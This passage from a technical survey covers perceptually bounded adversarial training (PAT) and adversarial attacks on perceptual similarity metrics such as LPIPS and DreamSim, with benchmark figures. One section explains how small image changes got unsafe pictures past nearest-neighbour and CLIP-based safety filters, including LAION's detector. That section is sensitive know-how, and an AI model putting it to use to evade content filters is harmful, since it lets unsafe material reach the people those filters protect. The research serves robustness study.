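Adding the projection cut self-bounded PAT's union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. The projected classifier was more accurate under L-infinity, L2 and ReColorAdv attacks. It was less accurate only under warps, where the drop from 46.4% to 17.9% lowered the union accuracy. Training without projection with a limit of 0.4 gave nearly the same union accuracy as training with projection at 0.5, so Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that skipping the projection raises the effective limit.

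Part of PAT's gain on CIFAR-10 therefore came from training examples beyond the nominal limit. This is a legitimate way to train, since only the test has to respect a limit. But a classifier trained strictly within an LPIPS distance of 0.5 would have scored only slightly better than one trained on L2 changes (5.8% against 4.0%).

Size also explains much of the difference between the two versions of PAT. On average, the distance between the CIFAR-10 test images and their originals exceeded the training limit by 76% for self-bounded PAT, but by only 13% for AlexNet-bounded PAT. When Laidlaw and colleagues lowered the AlexNet version's limit to 0.7, its advantage disappeared.

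### What PAT costs

AlexNet-bounded PAT classified 71.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 85.0% for L2 training and 94.8% for normal training. It made almost twice as many mistakes on these images as L2 training did, which is a poor tradeoff unless attacks are common. Self-bounded PAT did better, at 82.4%. On ImageNet-100, both versions were within three points of L2 training, so PAT doesn't always lose as much accuracy as it did on CIFAR-10.

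PAT is also less robust than L-infinity training to L-infinity attacks, which most defences target. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version of PAT had 28.7% accuracy under L-infinity attack, compared with 49.0% for L-infinity training. L-infinity training is therefore the better choice when the attacker is known to stay within an L-infinity bound of 8/255.

Step 2 of the training procedure raises accuracy on unaltered images but lowers union accuracy. If Fast-LPA instead attacks every image, including those the classifier already gets wrong, self-bounded PAT's union accuracy rises from 21.9% to 26.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images falls from 82.4% to 74.5%. Union accuracy also depends on how Fast-LPA sets its penalty, and fell to 8.1% when the penalty was held constant instead of raised during the attack.

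Self-bounded training took about 12 hours for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card of the time, and about five days on four cards for ImageNet-100.

### Attacks made for testing

A fairer comparison would also tune the limit used in pixel-norm training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had already shown how much that limit matters. It introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. The first version had six attacks: L1 changes, smooth warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise (patterns of fine stripes). The snow attack scatters flakes over the picture and adjusts their brightness and direction to fool the classifier.

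Each attack runs at six strengths. The score for one attack is

100 × (sum of the classifier's six accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against that attack).

If a classifier's accuracies add up to 210 points and the specialists' add up to 350, the classifier scores 60. Dividing by the specialists' total keeps an unusually strong attack from dominating the average.

Even within pixel-norm training, the norm and the limit make a large difference to robustness against new attacks. On ImageNet-100, raising the L2 training limit from 600 to 2,400 increased the average score from 40.0 to 50.7 but reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 84.7% to 76.8%. With L-infinity training, the average score peaked at 42.3. Raising the L-infinity limit beyond 4/255 improved robustness to L-infinity attacks for a while but reduced robustness to the six others.

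A 2023 rewrite of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, tested PAT against eight main attacks. It dropped L1 changes and fog, kept the other four types, and added overlaid wood grain, coloured polygons, pixelation and shifted colour bands. The new score is the average accuracy over the eight attacks. On a 100-class subset, PAT scored 26.2% and the best pixel-norm training scored 22.6%, a much smaller lead for PAT than in the 2021 tests.

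The four additions are a harder test of PAT's central idea, because Laidlaw and colleagues could not have adjusted their method to them. But many of the benchmark's attacks are easy to see. Kaufmann and colleagues checked with human viewers that the images kept their meaning, but did not check whether the changes were invisible. PAT is designed to defend against changes people can't see, so even a small gain here is encouraging.

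### Keeping the features together

Adding a second training goal to PAT raised its score on the same subset from 26.2% to 29.5%. The method, variation regularisation, comes from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. It penalises what they call variation, the average over the training images of

max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, taken over all pairs x₁, x₂ in the allowed set of one original,

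where h(x) stands for the features that the classifier extracts just before choosing a label.

Ordinary adversarial training only trains the classifier to label the worst allowed image correctly. Two altered versions of a cat image can therefore produce very different features, as long as both stay on the "cat" side of the decision boundary. A slightly different attack might push the features further in the same direction and across the boundary. Penalising variation in the features pulls those of all allowed versions of an image together, which leaves more room for changes that didn't occur in training.

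The mathematical support is a bound on how much worse a classifier can do under a new threat model than under the one it trained on. The bound grows with variation, and under certain conditions the defender can lower it without knowing the new attack. However, the bound does not identify which new attacks meet those conditions. *Position* (2024), which reviews work on defending against many attacks, notes that researchers still know little about which other attacks a given defence will cover. It also reports that a stronger penalty improves robustness to unforeseen attacks but lowers accuracy on unaltered images, the same trade-off as raising PAT's limit.

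### A cheaper version for ordinary damage

Accidental corruptions, such as blur, sensor noise or bad weather, also degrade images. Klim Kireev and colleagues adapted perceptual training to this problem in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), alters a network's activations directly instead of searching for an image that produces the altered activations.

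Suppose the metric uses a single layer of the classifier. Write φ(x) for that layer's activations and h for the rest of the network, so that F(x) = h(φ(x)). The exact problem is to maximise

loss(h(φ(x + δ))), subject to ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖₂ ≤ ε.

RLAT gives the change in the activations its own name, s, and then drops the requirement that some real image must cause it:

maximise loss(h(φ(x) + s)), subject to ‖s‖₂ ≤ ε.

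This limit is an ordinary L2 ball, so projection only requires shrinking s. However, s can describe activations that no image would produce. For example, if two features both equal the brightness of one pixel, they always agree on real images, but s could raise one and lower the other. The relaxed problem allows every change that the exact one does, plus these impossible ones, so its true maximum is at least as high. With several layers, RLAT adds a separate change at each layer, each with its own limit, and computes them all in a single attack step.

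Kireev and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-100-C, which apply 15 kinds of random damage at five strengths. They tuned each method's settings for this task, except for PAT on ImageNet-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, damaged | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
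| PAT | 93.4% | 80.6% | 71.5% | 45.2% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| AugMix and RLAT | 94.8% | 89.6% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

AugMix mixes random edits into the training images and, in the version shown, also penalises the classifier for making different predictions on different edits of the same image. It helped far more than RLAT. RLAT's lead over plain L2 training was under one point on both datasets, though it added one to two points on top of AugMix. Its clearer advantage is that it trains faster than PAT. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours with RLAT, 9.4 with PAT and 1.3 with pixel norms. The PAT figures for ImageNet-100 come from ready-made classifiers with a different architecture, so RLAT and PAT can be compared fairly only on CIFAR-10.

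Laidlaw and colleagues had reported that PAT was better than L2 training on the same kinds of damage, but the two papers used different measures. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the damage raises a classifier's error rate. By that measure, a classifier whose error rate goes from 28% to 40% beats one that goes from 5% to 25%, although it gets more of the damaged pictures wrong. The training limits also differed, because the best limits for accidental damage are much smaller than those for attacks. On damaged CIFAR-10 images, L-infinity training gave 82.7% accuracy at 1/255 but 73.8% at 8/255, slightly worse than normal training.

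### PAT among later defences

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison. It tests 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. For each of the 180 combinations, a classifier's score is its accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a smaller network trained on exactly that attack. The paper ranks the classifiers once by average score and once by lowest score.

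PAT with variation regularisation ranked first on worst-case score and plain PAT second, but they scored only 3.30 and 3.04. This means that under at least one attack, PAT kept about 3% of the accuracy that a specialist achieved. All 16 defences scored lower than guessing among ten classes, which would be right 10% of the time and so score at least 10.

PAT's lead in this ranking also depends partly on the metric. One of the nine attack types is the LPIPS attack, in which a classifier must withstand both PPGD and LPA, and PAT had trained against a version of it. In the 2021 tests, classifiers trained against pixel-norm attacks reached at most 0.3% accuracy under LPA on CIFAR-10, so this one attack type could reduce their scores almost to zero.

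PAT came sixth on average score, which depends less on any one attack. The winner had trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity changes together, with extra data. It scored 67.8 and classified 88.9% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 71.6% for PAT. PAT had the best score of all 16 against StAdv, 50.4, so its strength on warps held up in independent tests.

Some of PAT's deficit may come from limited training data. When Dai and colleagues added a million synthetic images to PAT's training, a small ResNet-18 reached an average of 69.1, higher than the winner's score, though they used faster and possibly weaker pixel-norm attacks in that experiment. The worst-case score barely changed. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the classifier became weaker against smooth warps.

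The choice of network may matter more than the choice of distance. On the full ImageNet version of the 2023 benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 with L-infinity training at 4/255 scored 7.9%, while a vision transformer (a newer type of network) trained at the same limit scored 25.8%. DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, scored 27.7%. PAT's 26.2% comes from the easier 100-class subset, so it can't be ranked against these scores. But its 3.6-point gain over the best pixel-norm training on that subset is small compared with the 18-point gap between the ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. These comparisons don't include PAT applied to a large modern network.

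PAT also has no category on the field's main leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which has rankings for L-infinity attacks, L2 attacks and common corruptions, but none for perceptually limited attacks. The MultiRobustBench results, which date from 2023 and cover only CIFAR-10, support using PAT when warps are a serious concern and some loss of ordinary accuracy is acceptable, but not as a general replacement for pixel-norm training with more data.

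## Small changes that fool the metric itself

Perceptual attacks and perceptual training both rely on the metric's distances being accurate. But LPIPS, DISTS and DreamSim compute those distances with neural networks, so anyone with access to the network can search for images for which the metric gives the wrong distance, much as PGD searches for images that a classifier mislabels.

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes, but almost any edit slightly changes a metric's score, so attacks on metrics need a different measure of success. One option is to push the distance as far as possible under some other limit and report the change. That makes metrics hard to compare because, as Ghildyal and Liu (2023) point out in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, a 10% change in one metric's score is not equal to a 10% change in another's. They instead test how the metric ranks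 two altered versions of a reference. The attack succeeds when the metric switches its choice of the closer version, although people would not. This treats the metric as a classifier with two labels, using people's votes to determine the correct one.

An attacker may want to raise the distance between images that look alike, for example to upload a copyrighted picture without a copy detector finding the match. An attacker may also want to lower the distance between images that look different, so that a visible change counts as a small one. This second error is more serious for a threat model that limits perceptual distance.

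*E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) shows that ordinary LPIPS fails badly under attacks that give nearly identical images a large distance or visibly different images a small one. It fails even though metrics might seem harder to fool than classifiers. The paper notes that an attack on LPIPS has to change features throughout the network, while an attack on a classifier only has to change the output layer.

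### Pushing LPIPS down and up

Kettunen and colleagues ran one attack in each direction on 30 photographs. They used two versions of LPIPS, one built on VGG and the other on SqueezeNet, a compact classifier.

The first attack tests whether LPIPS can stay low while the picture changes visibly. It takes a source photograph a and an unrelated photograph b, and looks for the image x that minimises

‖x − b‖₂², subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε.

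The limit ε is the LPIPS distance between the source photograph a and a slightly noisy copy of it. If LPIPS matched human vision, any image x within this limit would look about as close to a as the noisy copy does. Instead, the attack moved x far towards the other photograph. On average, the L2 distance from a to x was about 16 times the distance from a to the noisy copy when LPIPS used VGG, and about 15 times when it used SqueezeNet.

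The second attack tests the opposite error by maximising

d(a, x), subject to ‖a − x‖₂² ≤ ε.

With VGG, the distance between the altered copy and its original was 3.12 times the average distance between two different photographs in the dataset. With SqueezeNet, it was 1.74 times. Both figures use the original LPIPS formula. The threat-model version takes the square root, which would reduce 3.12 to about 1.8, so a nearly unchanged photograph would still be further from its original than a typical unrelated one.

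Kettunen and colleagues did not run a human study for either attack. They relied on L2 distance and their own inspection of the images. That is probably enough for the first attack, where the results look very different from the source. It is weaker evidence for the second, because a small L2 change can still be visible.

*R-LPIPS* reports a larger test of the second kind, on the ImageNet-100 validation photographs. Its attack changed each colour value by at most 0.05 and gave nearly every altered image an LPIPS distance above 0.5. The paper calls these changes nearly imperceptible, but if colour values run from 0 to 1, the limit is about 13 levels out of 255. Laidlaw and colleagues found that people often notice changes of only 8 levels, so some of the large LPIPS distances may reflect differences that people can see.

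### Steep and flat directions

The shape of LPIPS around a single image helps explain why both attacks work. The distance from an image to itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so its gradient there is also zero. For a small change v, the distance therefore depends on the second derivatives:

d(a, a + v) ≈ ½ vᵀHv.

If J is the Jacobian of the weighted features, H is 2JᵀJ, twice the matrix in the PPGD step. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of H give the metric's response in its most and least sensitive directions.

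Kettunen and colleagues estimated the largest and smallest eigenvalues for ten photographs and found that the largest was on average about 112 million times the smallest. Two small changes of equal L2 length can therefore produce LPIPS distances that differ by that factor. A change in the flattest direction can also be about 10,600 times (the square root of 112 million) as long as one in the steepest direction and still produce the same LPIPS distance. Attackers look for steep directions to raise the distance and flat ones to keep it low.

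The images from the first attack show that LPIPS barely responds to some changes people can easily see, although the ratio alone doesn't prove that LPIPS is wrong.

### Reversing a unanimous choice

Ghildyal and Liu compared many metrics under the same attacks. From the 36,344 triples in the BAPPS test data, they kept the 12,227 on which all five voters picked the same image. This left out close calls, where a reversed ranking might be defensible. The images were 64 × 64 pixels.

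For each triple, the attack altered only the image that the metric put closer to the reference. If s₁ is that image's distance and s₂ is the other's, the attack maximises

(s₂ / (s₁ + s₂) − 1)².

With s₁ = 0.2 and s₂ = 0.6, the fraction is 0.75 and the loss is 0.0625. Raising s₁ to 0.7 lowers the fraction to 0.46. Any fraction below 0.5 means the other image is closer, so the ranking has reversed.

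The PGD version took up to 30 small steps and could change each colour value by about 4 levels out of 255, half the usual limit of 8. A second attack changed a single pixel. It used an evolutionary search, which tries many candidate pixels and colours and builds on the best ones, so it needed only the metric's output, not its gradients.

| Metric | Correct before the attack | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
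|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM | 83.3% | 99.9% | 31% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

The last two columns count only rankings that the metric originally had right. WaDIQaM is another learned metric.

Metrics that agreed with people more often were not necessarily more robust. AlexNet LPIPS agreed with people most often, yet PGD reversed more than three-quarters of its correct rankings, and changing a single pixel reversed even more. DISTS was almost as accurate and resisted PGD best, but changing one pixel reversed two-thirds of its rankings. SSIM showed the opposite pattern, resisting the one-pixel attack better than PGD, so testing with one attack is not enough to rank metrics by robustness.

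The PGD figures for LPIPS are also too low. With larger steps but the same overall limit, PGD reversed 88% of AlexNet LPIPS's correct rankings and 94% of VGG LPIPS's, while the figure for L2 rose only from 24% to 25%. A single large step worked just as well against L2, probably because the L2 gradient keeps pushing each pixel directly away from the reference. A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so an attack gains more from repeated steps.

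### What counts as invisible

Ghildyal and Liu judged the visibility of the changes themselves, without a panel of viewers, and chose 30 PGD steps after inspecting the altered images. The PGD changes that reversed AlexNet LPIPS's judgments were small, with a root-mean-square size of 1.3 levels out of 255.

The one-pixel changes are more likely to be visible. In the printed example, the root-mean-square change over the patch is 1.38 levels, but only one of the 4,096 pixels changed. If that pixel's three colour values changed equally, each moved by 1.38 × 64, or about 88 levels. A viewer might well spot such a dot on an enlarged patch, but it would rarely change which of two images looks more like the reference, particularly when all five voters had agreed. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the rankings are wrong than that the changes are invisible.

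### Close calls

PGD reversed a quarter of L2's correct rankings, even though L2 has no hidden features to exploit. This was possible because some pairs of distances were already nearly equal. A reversal rate therefore depends both on how much an attack can change the distances and on how far apart they were at the start.

LPIPS rankings are easier to reverse when the gap between the two distances is smaller. When AlexNet LPIPS rankings matched human judgments, the distances differed by 0.169 on average, and PGD reversed 78% of the rankings. When they didn't match, the average gap was only 0.024, and PGD reversed 99%.

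Results vary even more on two other datasets of 256 × 256-pixel images. One consists of PieAPP triples on which people strongly preferred one image. The other, CLIC, comes from a competition between image-compression methods.

| Metric | PieAPP, reversed by PGD | CLIC, reversed by PGD |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 6.1% | 99.5% |
| SSIM | 36.8% | 100% |
| DISTS | 3.7% | 87.0% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 73.3% | 100% |

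Ghildyal and Liu suggest that the PieAPP rankings are harder to reverse because the gaps are larger. L2's good result on BAPPS therefore does not hold in general. AlexNet LPIPS's rankings were easy to reverse on all three datasets. On CLIC, they remained so at 768 × 768 pixels, where PGD reversed 99.7% of its correct rankings, compared with 32.5% of DISTS's.

A further test reversed the attack, using PGD to alter the image that was further from the reference until the metric put it closer. This reversed 59.9% of AlexNet LPIPS's correct rankings, with changes about as small as before. Lowering the distance seems somewhat harder than raising it, perhaps because it requires hiding an existing distortion instead of adding a new one. In thousands of cases, the attack still made LPIPS rank the image that every voter had rejected as closer.

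### Warps that carry over to other metrics

An attacker may not know which metric a system uses. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes examples against one metric and tries them on another without access to it.

Ghildyal and Liu used AlexNet LPIPS as the source and StAdv-style warps as the attack. The warps reversed 4,658 of its 11,303 correct rankings. The researchers dropped every example with a root-mean-square change above 3 levels, which left 3,327, and then removed those whose changes did not look strictly imperceptible to them. They tried the remaining 2,726 on other metrics, some of them designed to tolerate small shifts:

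- PIM learned from neighbouring video frames, without human judgments.
- E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the two images.
- ST-LPIPS, an earlier design by Ghildyal and Liu, changes parts of the LPIPS network.

In a stronger version of the test, they added 20 PGD steps against AlexNet LPIPS to each warped image.

| Metric | Correct before the attack | Reversed by warps | Reversed by warps and PGD |
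|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 77% | 4% | 12% |
| SSIM | 77% | 4% | 26% |
| FSIMc | 74% | 10% | 19% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 85% | 6% | 43% |
| DISTS | 89% | 6% | 33% |
| E-LPIPS | 90% | 21% | 33% |
| PIM-1 | 91% | 31% | 39% |
| ST-LPIPS (AlexNet) | 91% | 4% | 13% |

FSIMc, an older metric that uses hand-designed features, was the weakest of the five traditional metrics under warps alone. The other four lost between 2% and 4% of their correct rankings. PIM lost 31% although it tolerates ordinary small shifts well, so handling a uniform shift does not make a metric robust to a warp that an attacker has optimised. E-LPIPS lost 21% despite its random transformations.

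ST-LPIPS was highly accurate and few transferred examples fooled it, so a metric can have both properties. But when PGD attacked each metric directly, with full access to it, it reversed 82% of ST-LPIPS's correct rankings on small PieAPP images, close to the 85% for AlexNet LPIPS. The transferred warps probably missed ST-LPIPS's weak points because they had been made to exploit another network's.

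The selection of examples may also exaggerate transfer. The warps had to fool AlexNet LPIPS with very little change, which favours triples where its two distances were close, and for some of these triples the distances may be close under other metrics too. Transfer was much weaker on PieAPP's clearer comparisons, where 635 PGD examples made against AlexNet LPIPS reversed 11.4% of VGG LPIPS's correct rankings, 3.9% of PIM-1's, 1.4% of E-LPIPS's and 0.4% of L2's.

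### DreamSim and its component networks

DreamSim uses larger and newer networks than LPIPS, but it is no harder to fool. In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) attacked it on the NIGHTS triples with Auto-PGD. They altered only the reference image, so the attack could change its distances to both other images at once. The table shows how often each metric's results still matched human judgments under different L2 limits. Guessing would score 50%.

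| Metric | Unaltered | Limit 0.5 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 93.9% | 29.9% | 8.4% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| OpenCLIP | 95.5% | 72.3% | 42.3% | 11.8% | 3.3% |
| DINO | 94.5% | 81.9% | 59.0% | 19.3% | 6.4% |
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

These limits are very small. An L2 change of 0.5 was enough to make DreamSim do worse than guessing. If colour values run from 0 to 1, spreading that change evenly over a 224 × 224 photograph moves each value by about a third of one level out of 255.

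DreamSim agreed with people slightly more often than any of its three component networks, but it was less robust than two of them. A metric that combines several networks can therefore be easier to fool than the most robust of them. This is probably because a large enough shift in the CLIP part of the joined vector can change the ranking by itself.

Ghazanfari and colleagues also attacked the distance directly. For each of 500 ImageNet photographs, they looked for a change with an L2 norm of at most 1 that moved DreamSim's features as far as possible. The average distance between a photograph and its altered copy was about 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees between their feature vectors. The paper's examples suggest that photographs this far apart normally show different things.

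The choice of attack matters as much for these metrics as it does for classifiers. At an L2 limit of 2, the older momentum iterative attack left DreamSim with a score of 52.7%, whereas Auto-PGD reduced it to 0.9%. A weak attack may also have understated the vulnerability of LPIPS in *R-LPIPS*, where PGD with a limit of 8/255 lowered agreement on BAPPS by at most about 15 percentage points. The drop was small partly because BAPPS includes split votes, and reversing a three-to-two decision lowers a metric's score on that triple by only 20 points. But Ghildyal and Liu's high reversal rates suggest that a stronger attack would have lowered agreement further.

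*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) confirms the results for DreamSim, also using Auto-PGD on the reference image. With an L-infinity limit of 4/255, DreamSim's score on NIGHTS fell from 96.2% to 0.5%. CLIP and DINO, which were not tuned on human judgments, fell to 0.0% and 1.1%. On BAPPS, all three scored 0.1% or less.

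### Getting unsafe images past a filter

Some systems classify a picture by finding its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. If the closest match is pornographic, for example, the system flags the picture as unsafe. Croce and colleagues built such a filter from 1,500 images, with 500 each in a safe class, an unsafe class and an in-between class for uncertain cases.

To get an unsafe picture past the filter, the attacker needs to lower its distance to safe pictures that look nothing like it. The attack changed the unsafe picture by up to 8/255 to bring its features closer to those of 16 safe pictures that were not in the filter's collection. The attacker knew which network computed the distance but had no access to the collection, a realistic assumption when a filter relies on a public network such as CLIP.

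| Metric | Unsafe images flagged, unaltered | Flagged after the attack | Classed as safe after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 86.8% | 12.7% | 77.1% |
| CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.0% |
| DreamSim | 95.6% | 5.4% | 84.0% |

The remaining images fell into the in-between class. The attack also worked in reverse, making DreamSim classify 96.0% of safe pictures as unsafe. At 8/255, some viewers would probably notice faint noise, but that hardly matters to someone trying to get a picture past an automatic filter.

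Raising distances can also defeat an image search. Croce and colleagues tested searches that take a photograph of a landmark in Oxford or Paris and look for other pictures of the same landmark. They changed each query image by up to 4/255 to move its features as far as possible from their original position. The search's precision fell close to zero with either CLIP or DreamSim. The same method could hide a copied image from a system that looks for its source.

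The weakness also affects classifiers that use the same features. LAION filtered LAION-5B, a very large public collection of images and captions, with a detector that runs a small classifier on CLIP's features. The detector caught 99.6% of unsafe test images. It caught 28.2% after an attack on the CLIP features alone, and none when the attacker also had access to the small classifier.

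## What a flawed metric does to a robustness claim

A good score under the NPTM means that a classifier kept its label on images near each original, as measured by a network. Readers usually want to know whether the classifier keeps its label on images that look the same to people. B is the set of images within the learned limit, d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, and B* is the set of images that people cannot tell from the original, d*(x, x̂) ≤ ε*. Correct answers throughout B guarantee correct answers throughout B* only if B contains all of B*. For this guarantee to hold, the metric network must give similar features to any two images that look the same to people.

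Perceptual threat models are circular because the evidence that the classifier agrees with human perception assumes that the metric network does too. That assumption is itself a robustness claim, and it is just as hard to check. For LPIPS and DreamSim in their ordinary forms, attacks on the metrics show that it is false.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled image per class would be enough to classify everything, because a new image would always be nearest to the labelled one from its own class.

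A perceptual limit requires much less than this. It only has to be accurate for altered versions of one picture, and doesn't have to place two different cats closer together than a cat and a lynx. The result doesn't rule out a good perceptual threat model, but it suggests that finding a better metric may be no easier than finding a better classifier.

### How each error changes the score

Underestimation lets visibly changed images into the allowed set, and overestimation keeps invisible changes out. The effect on a classifier's score depends on how the classifier responds:

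| What people see | Learned distance | Classifier's answer | Recorded as | Should count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different object | Small | Changes to match | A failure | Correct |
| A different object | Small | Stays the same | A success | An error |
| No change | Large | Changes | Nothing, as the image is not allowed | An error |

Suppose the metric's limit allows 20 of 100 test images to be altered so that people would label them differently. A classifier that always agrees with people will change its answer on those 20, so a thorough attack leaves it with a score of 80%. A classifier that never changes its answer within the limit scores 100%, even though it mislabels the altered versions of those 20 images, so the test ranks the two in the wrong order. Adversarial training on the altered images would also teach a classifier to give them the wrong labels.

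Overestimating distance raises the score. If invisible changes can fool a classifier on 30 of 100 images, but the metric puts every such change beyond the limit for 25 of those images, the classifier scores 95% instead of 70%. Because underestimation lowers the score, a score from a flawed metric is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the accuracy that readers care about.

As with pixel norms, changing the limit can't remove both errors. Wherever a metric is misaligned, a limit low enough to exclude every image whose correct label has changed also excludes some images that keep their original label. Tramèr and colleagues make this argument for any distance, including learned ones.

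In the last two rows of the table, the classifier and the metric make the same mistake. Either both respond too little to a change that people see, or both respond too much to one that people don't. Shared mistakes therefore make a classifier look more robust than it is. They are likely, because the two networks have often learned from the same photographs.

### When the classifier measures its own distance

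In a self-bounded attack, the classifier supplies the metric's features, so the two are especially likely to share mistakes. A short calculation shows how lenient this setup can be.

Let h(x) be the features that the classifier extracts just before its last layer. The score for class i is wᵢ·h(x) + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a constant. The margin of the correct class c over a rival j is then

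m(x) = v·h(x) + b_c − bⱼ, with v = w_c − wⱼ.

Suppose the distance includes h(x) without normalisation. A limit of ε on the whole distance then also limits the change in h(x) to ε. The constants cancel when one margin is subtracted from the other, which leaves

|m(x̂) − m(x)| = |v·(h(x̂) − h(x))| ≤ ‖v‖ε.

If the margin is 3, the vector v has length 2 and the limit is 1, the margin can fall by at most 2. It stays at 1 or more, so the classifier can't switch to the rival class. If the same holds for every other class, no attack within the limit can succeed. The calculation doesn't involve human judgment, so the classifier would pass whether the altered picture looked identical to the original or showed a different animal.

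A classifier could even pass because of a change in units. If every feature in h(x) becomes ten times larger and every weight ten times smaller, the classifier gives the same scores. But the same change to an image now covers ten times the distance in h(x), so a limit of 1 lets the margin move by only 0.2 instead of 2.

LPIPS prevents this by scaling activations to length one, and the guarantee then also depends on how large the activations were. Let a and b be the lengths of h(x) and h(x̂), and let ε limit the distance between their length-one versions. The change in the margin is now at most

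‖v‖(aε + |a − b|).

If both lengths are 10 and v still has length 2, a limit of 1 lets the margin change by up to 20. The margin of 3 is guaranteed to stay positive only if the limit is below 0.15. If the length also rises from 10 to 11, the limit must be below 0.05. LPIPS doesn't directly restrict either length, so a perceptual limit alone can't guarantee that the margin stays positive.

Real self-bounded attacks come fairly close to this case. For ResNet-50, Laidlaw and colleagues include in the distance the output of the last convolutional block, which the classifier only averages over positions before its final layer. This helps explain why self-bounded LPA was so much weaker than LPA with an AlexNet limit. Self-bounded LPA still fooled the classifier on roughly half of the images, so its limit was far from a guarantee of safety.

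### Classifiers that are too stable

Robustness tests usually treat an unchanged answer as a success. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argue that it can also be an error. They describe invariance-based adversarial examples, which people label differently from the original although the network's response stays the same.

To find these images, the researchers built a classifier that can run backwards, turning any set of final activations into an image. The classifier uses 1,000 of these activations as its scores for the ImageNet classes and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the ignored activations from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as VGG19,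 with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. A gradient search found images of the same kind for an ordinary ResNet-152, with approximately matching scores.

Two images can look completely different and still produce the same final outputs from a network. LPIPS has some protection against this because it also compares early layers, which keep more detail. DreamSim compares only one vector per image from each of its networks.

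*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* gives a simpler example. A classifier for handwritten digits might first turn every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white. Small pixel changes then rarely have an effect, because most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with values just below 0.5. Thresholding removes those strokes, so the classifier receives the same 1 as before even though people see a 4.

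For classifiers without such a threshold, the researchers searched for label-changing images automatically. They rotated, shifted and resized training digits of other classes until one nearly matched the original, then moved the original towards it. For the L0 attack, they kept only the groups of changed pixels that seemed to matter. Forty people then labelled the resulting images. The label changed 55% of the time for the L0 images, which differed from the originals in about 26 of 784 pixels on average, and 21% of the time for images made under an L-infinity limit of 0.3.

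On the L0 images that people had relabelled, an undefended classifier agreed with the new label 54% of the time. A classifier hardened against L0 changes agreed only 38% of the time, which suggests that its defence made it too stable. The other results are less clear. Another defended classifier agreed 58% of the time, and on the L-infinity images the undefended classifier never agreed with people, so hardening could not have lowered agreement there.

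Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of MNIST test images under any change within an L-infinity limit of 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of images made automatically within that limit and on 12% of images made by hand. People gave new labels to 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would do about equally well. The guarantee was valid, but it covered images for which the original label was no longer right.

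These limits are far larger than those used for photographs. A limit of 0.4 is almost 13 times the common limit of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that is about four times the medium L2 limit in the human study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off on photographs once classifiers can withstand much larger changes.

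It is also unclear how often an LPIPS limit of 0.5 allows changes that would make people label a photograph differently, because Laidlaw and colleagues asked viewers whether two images were the same, not what the altered image showed.

### What networks accept and people do not

Work from 2026 suggests that the mismatch between networks and people extends far beyond the edges of a norm limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the images that a network assigns to one class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, adjusted the pixels until the network passed that threshold, and repeated this many times. They then measured how varied the results were with the participation ratio,

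(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where each λᵢ is the variance of the images along one principal direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2. If the variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because one direction dominates.

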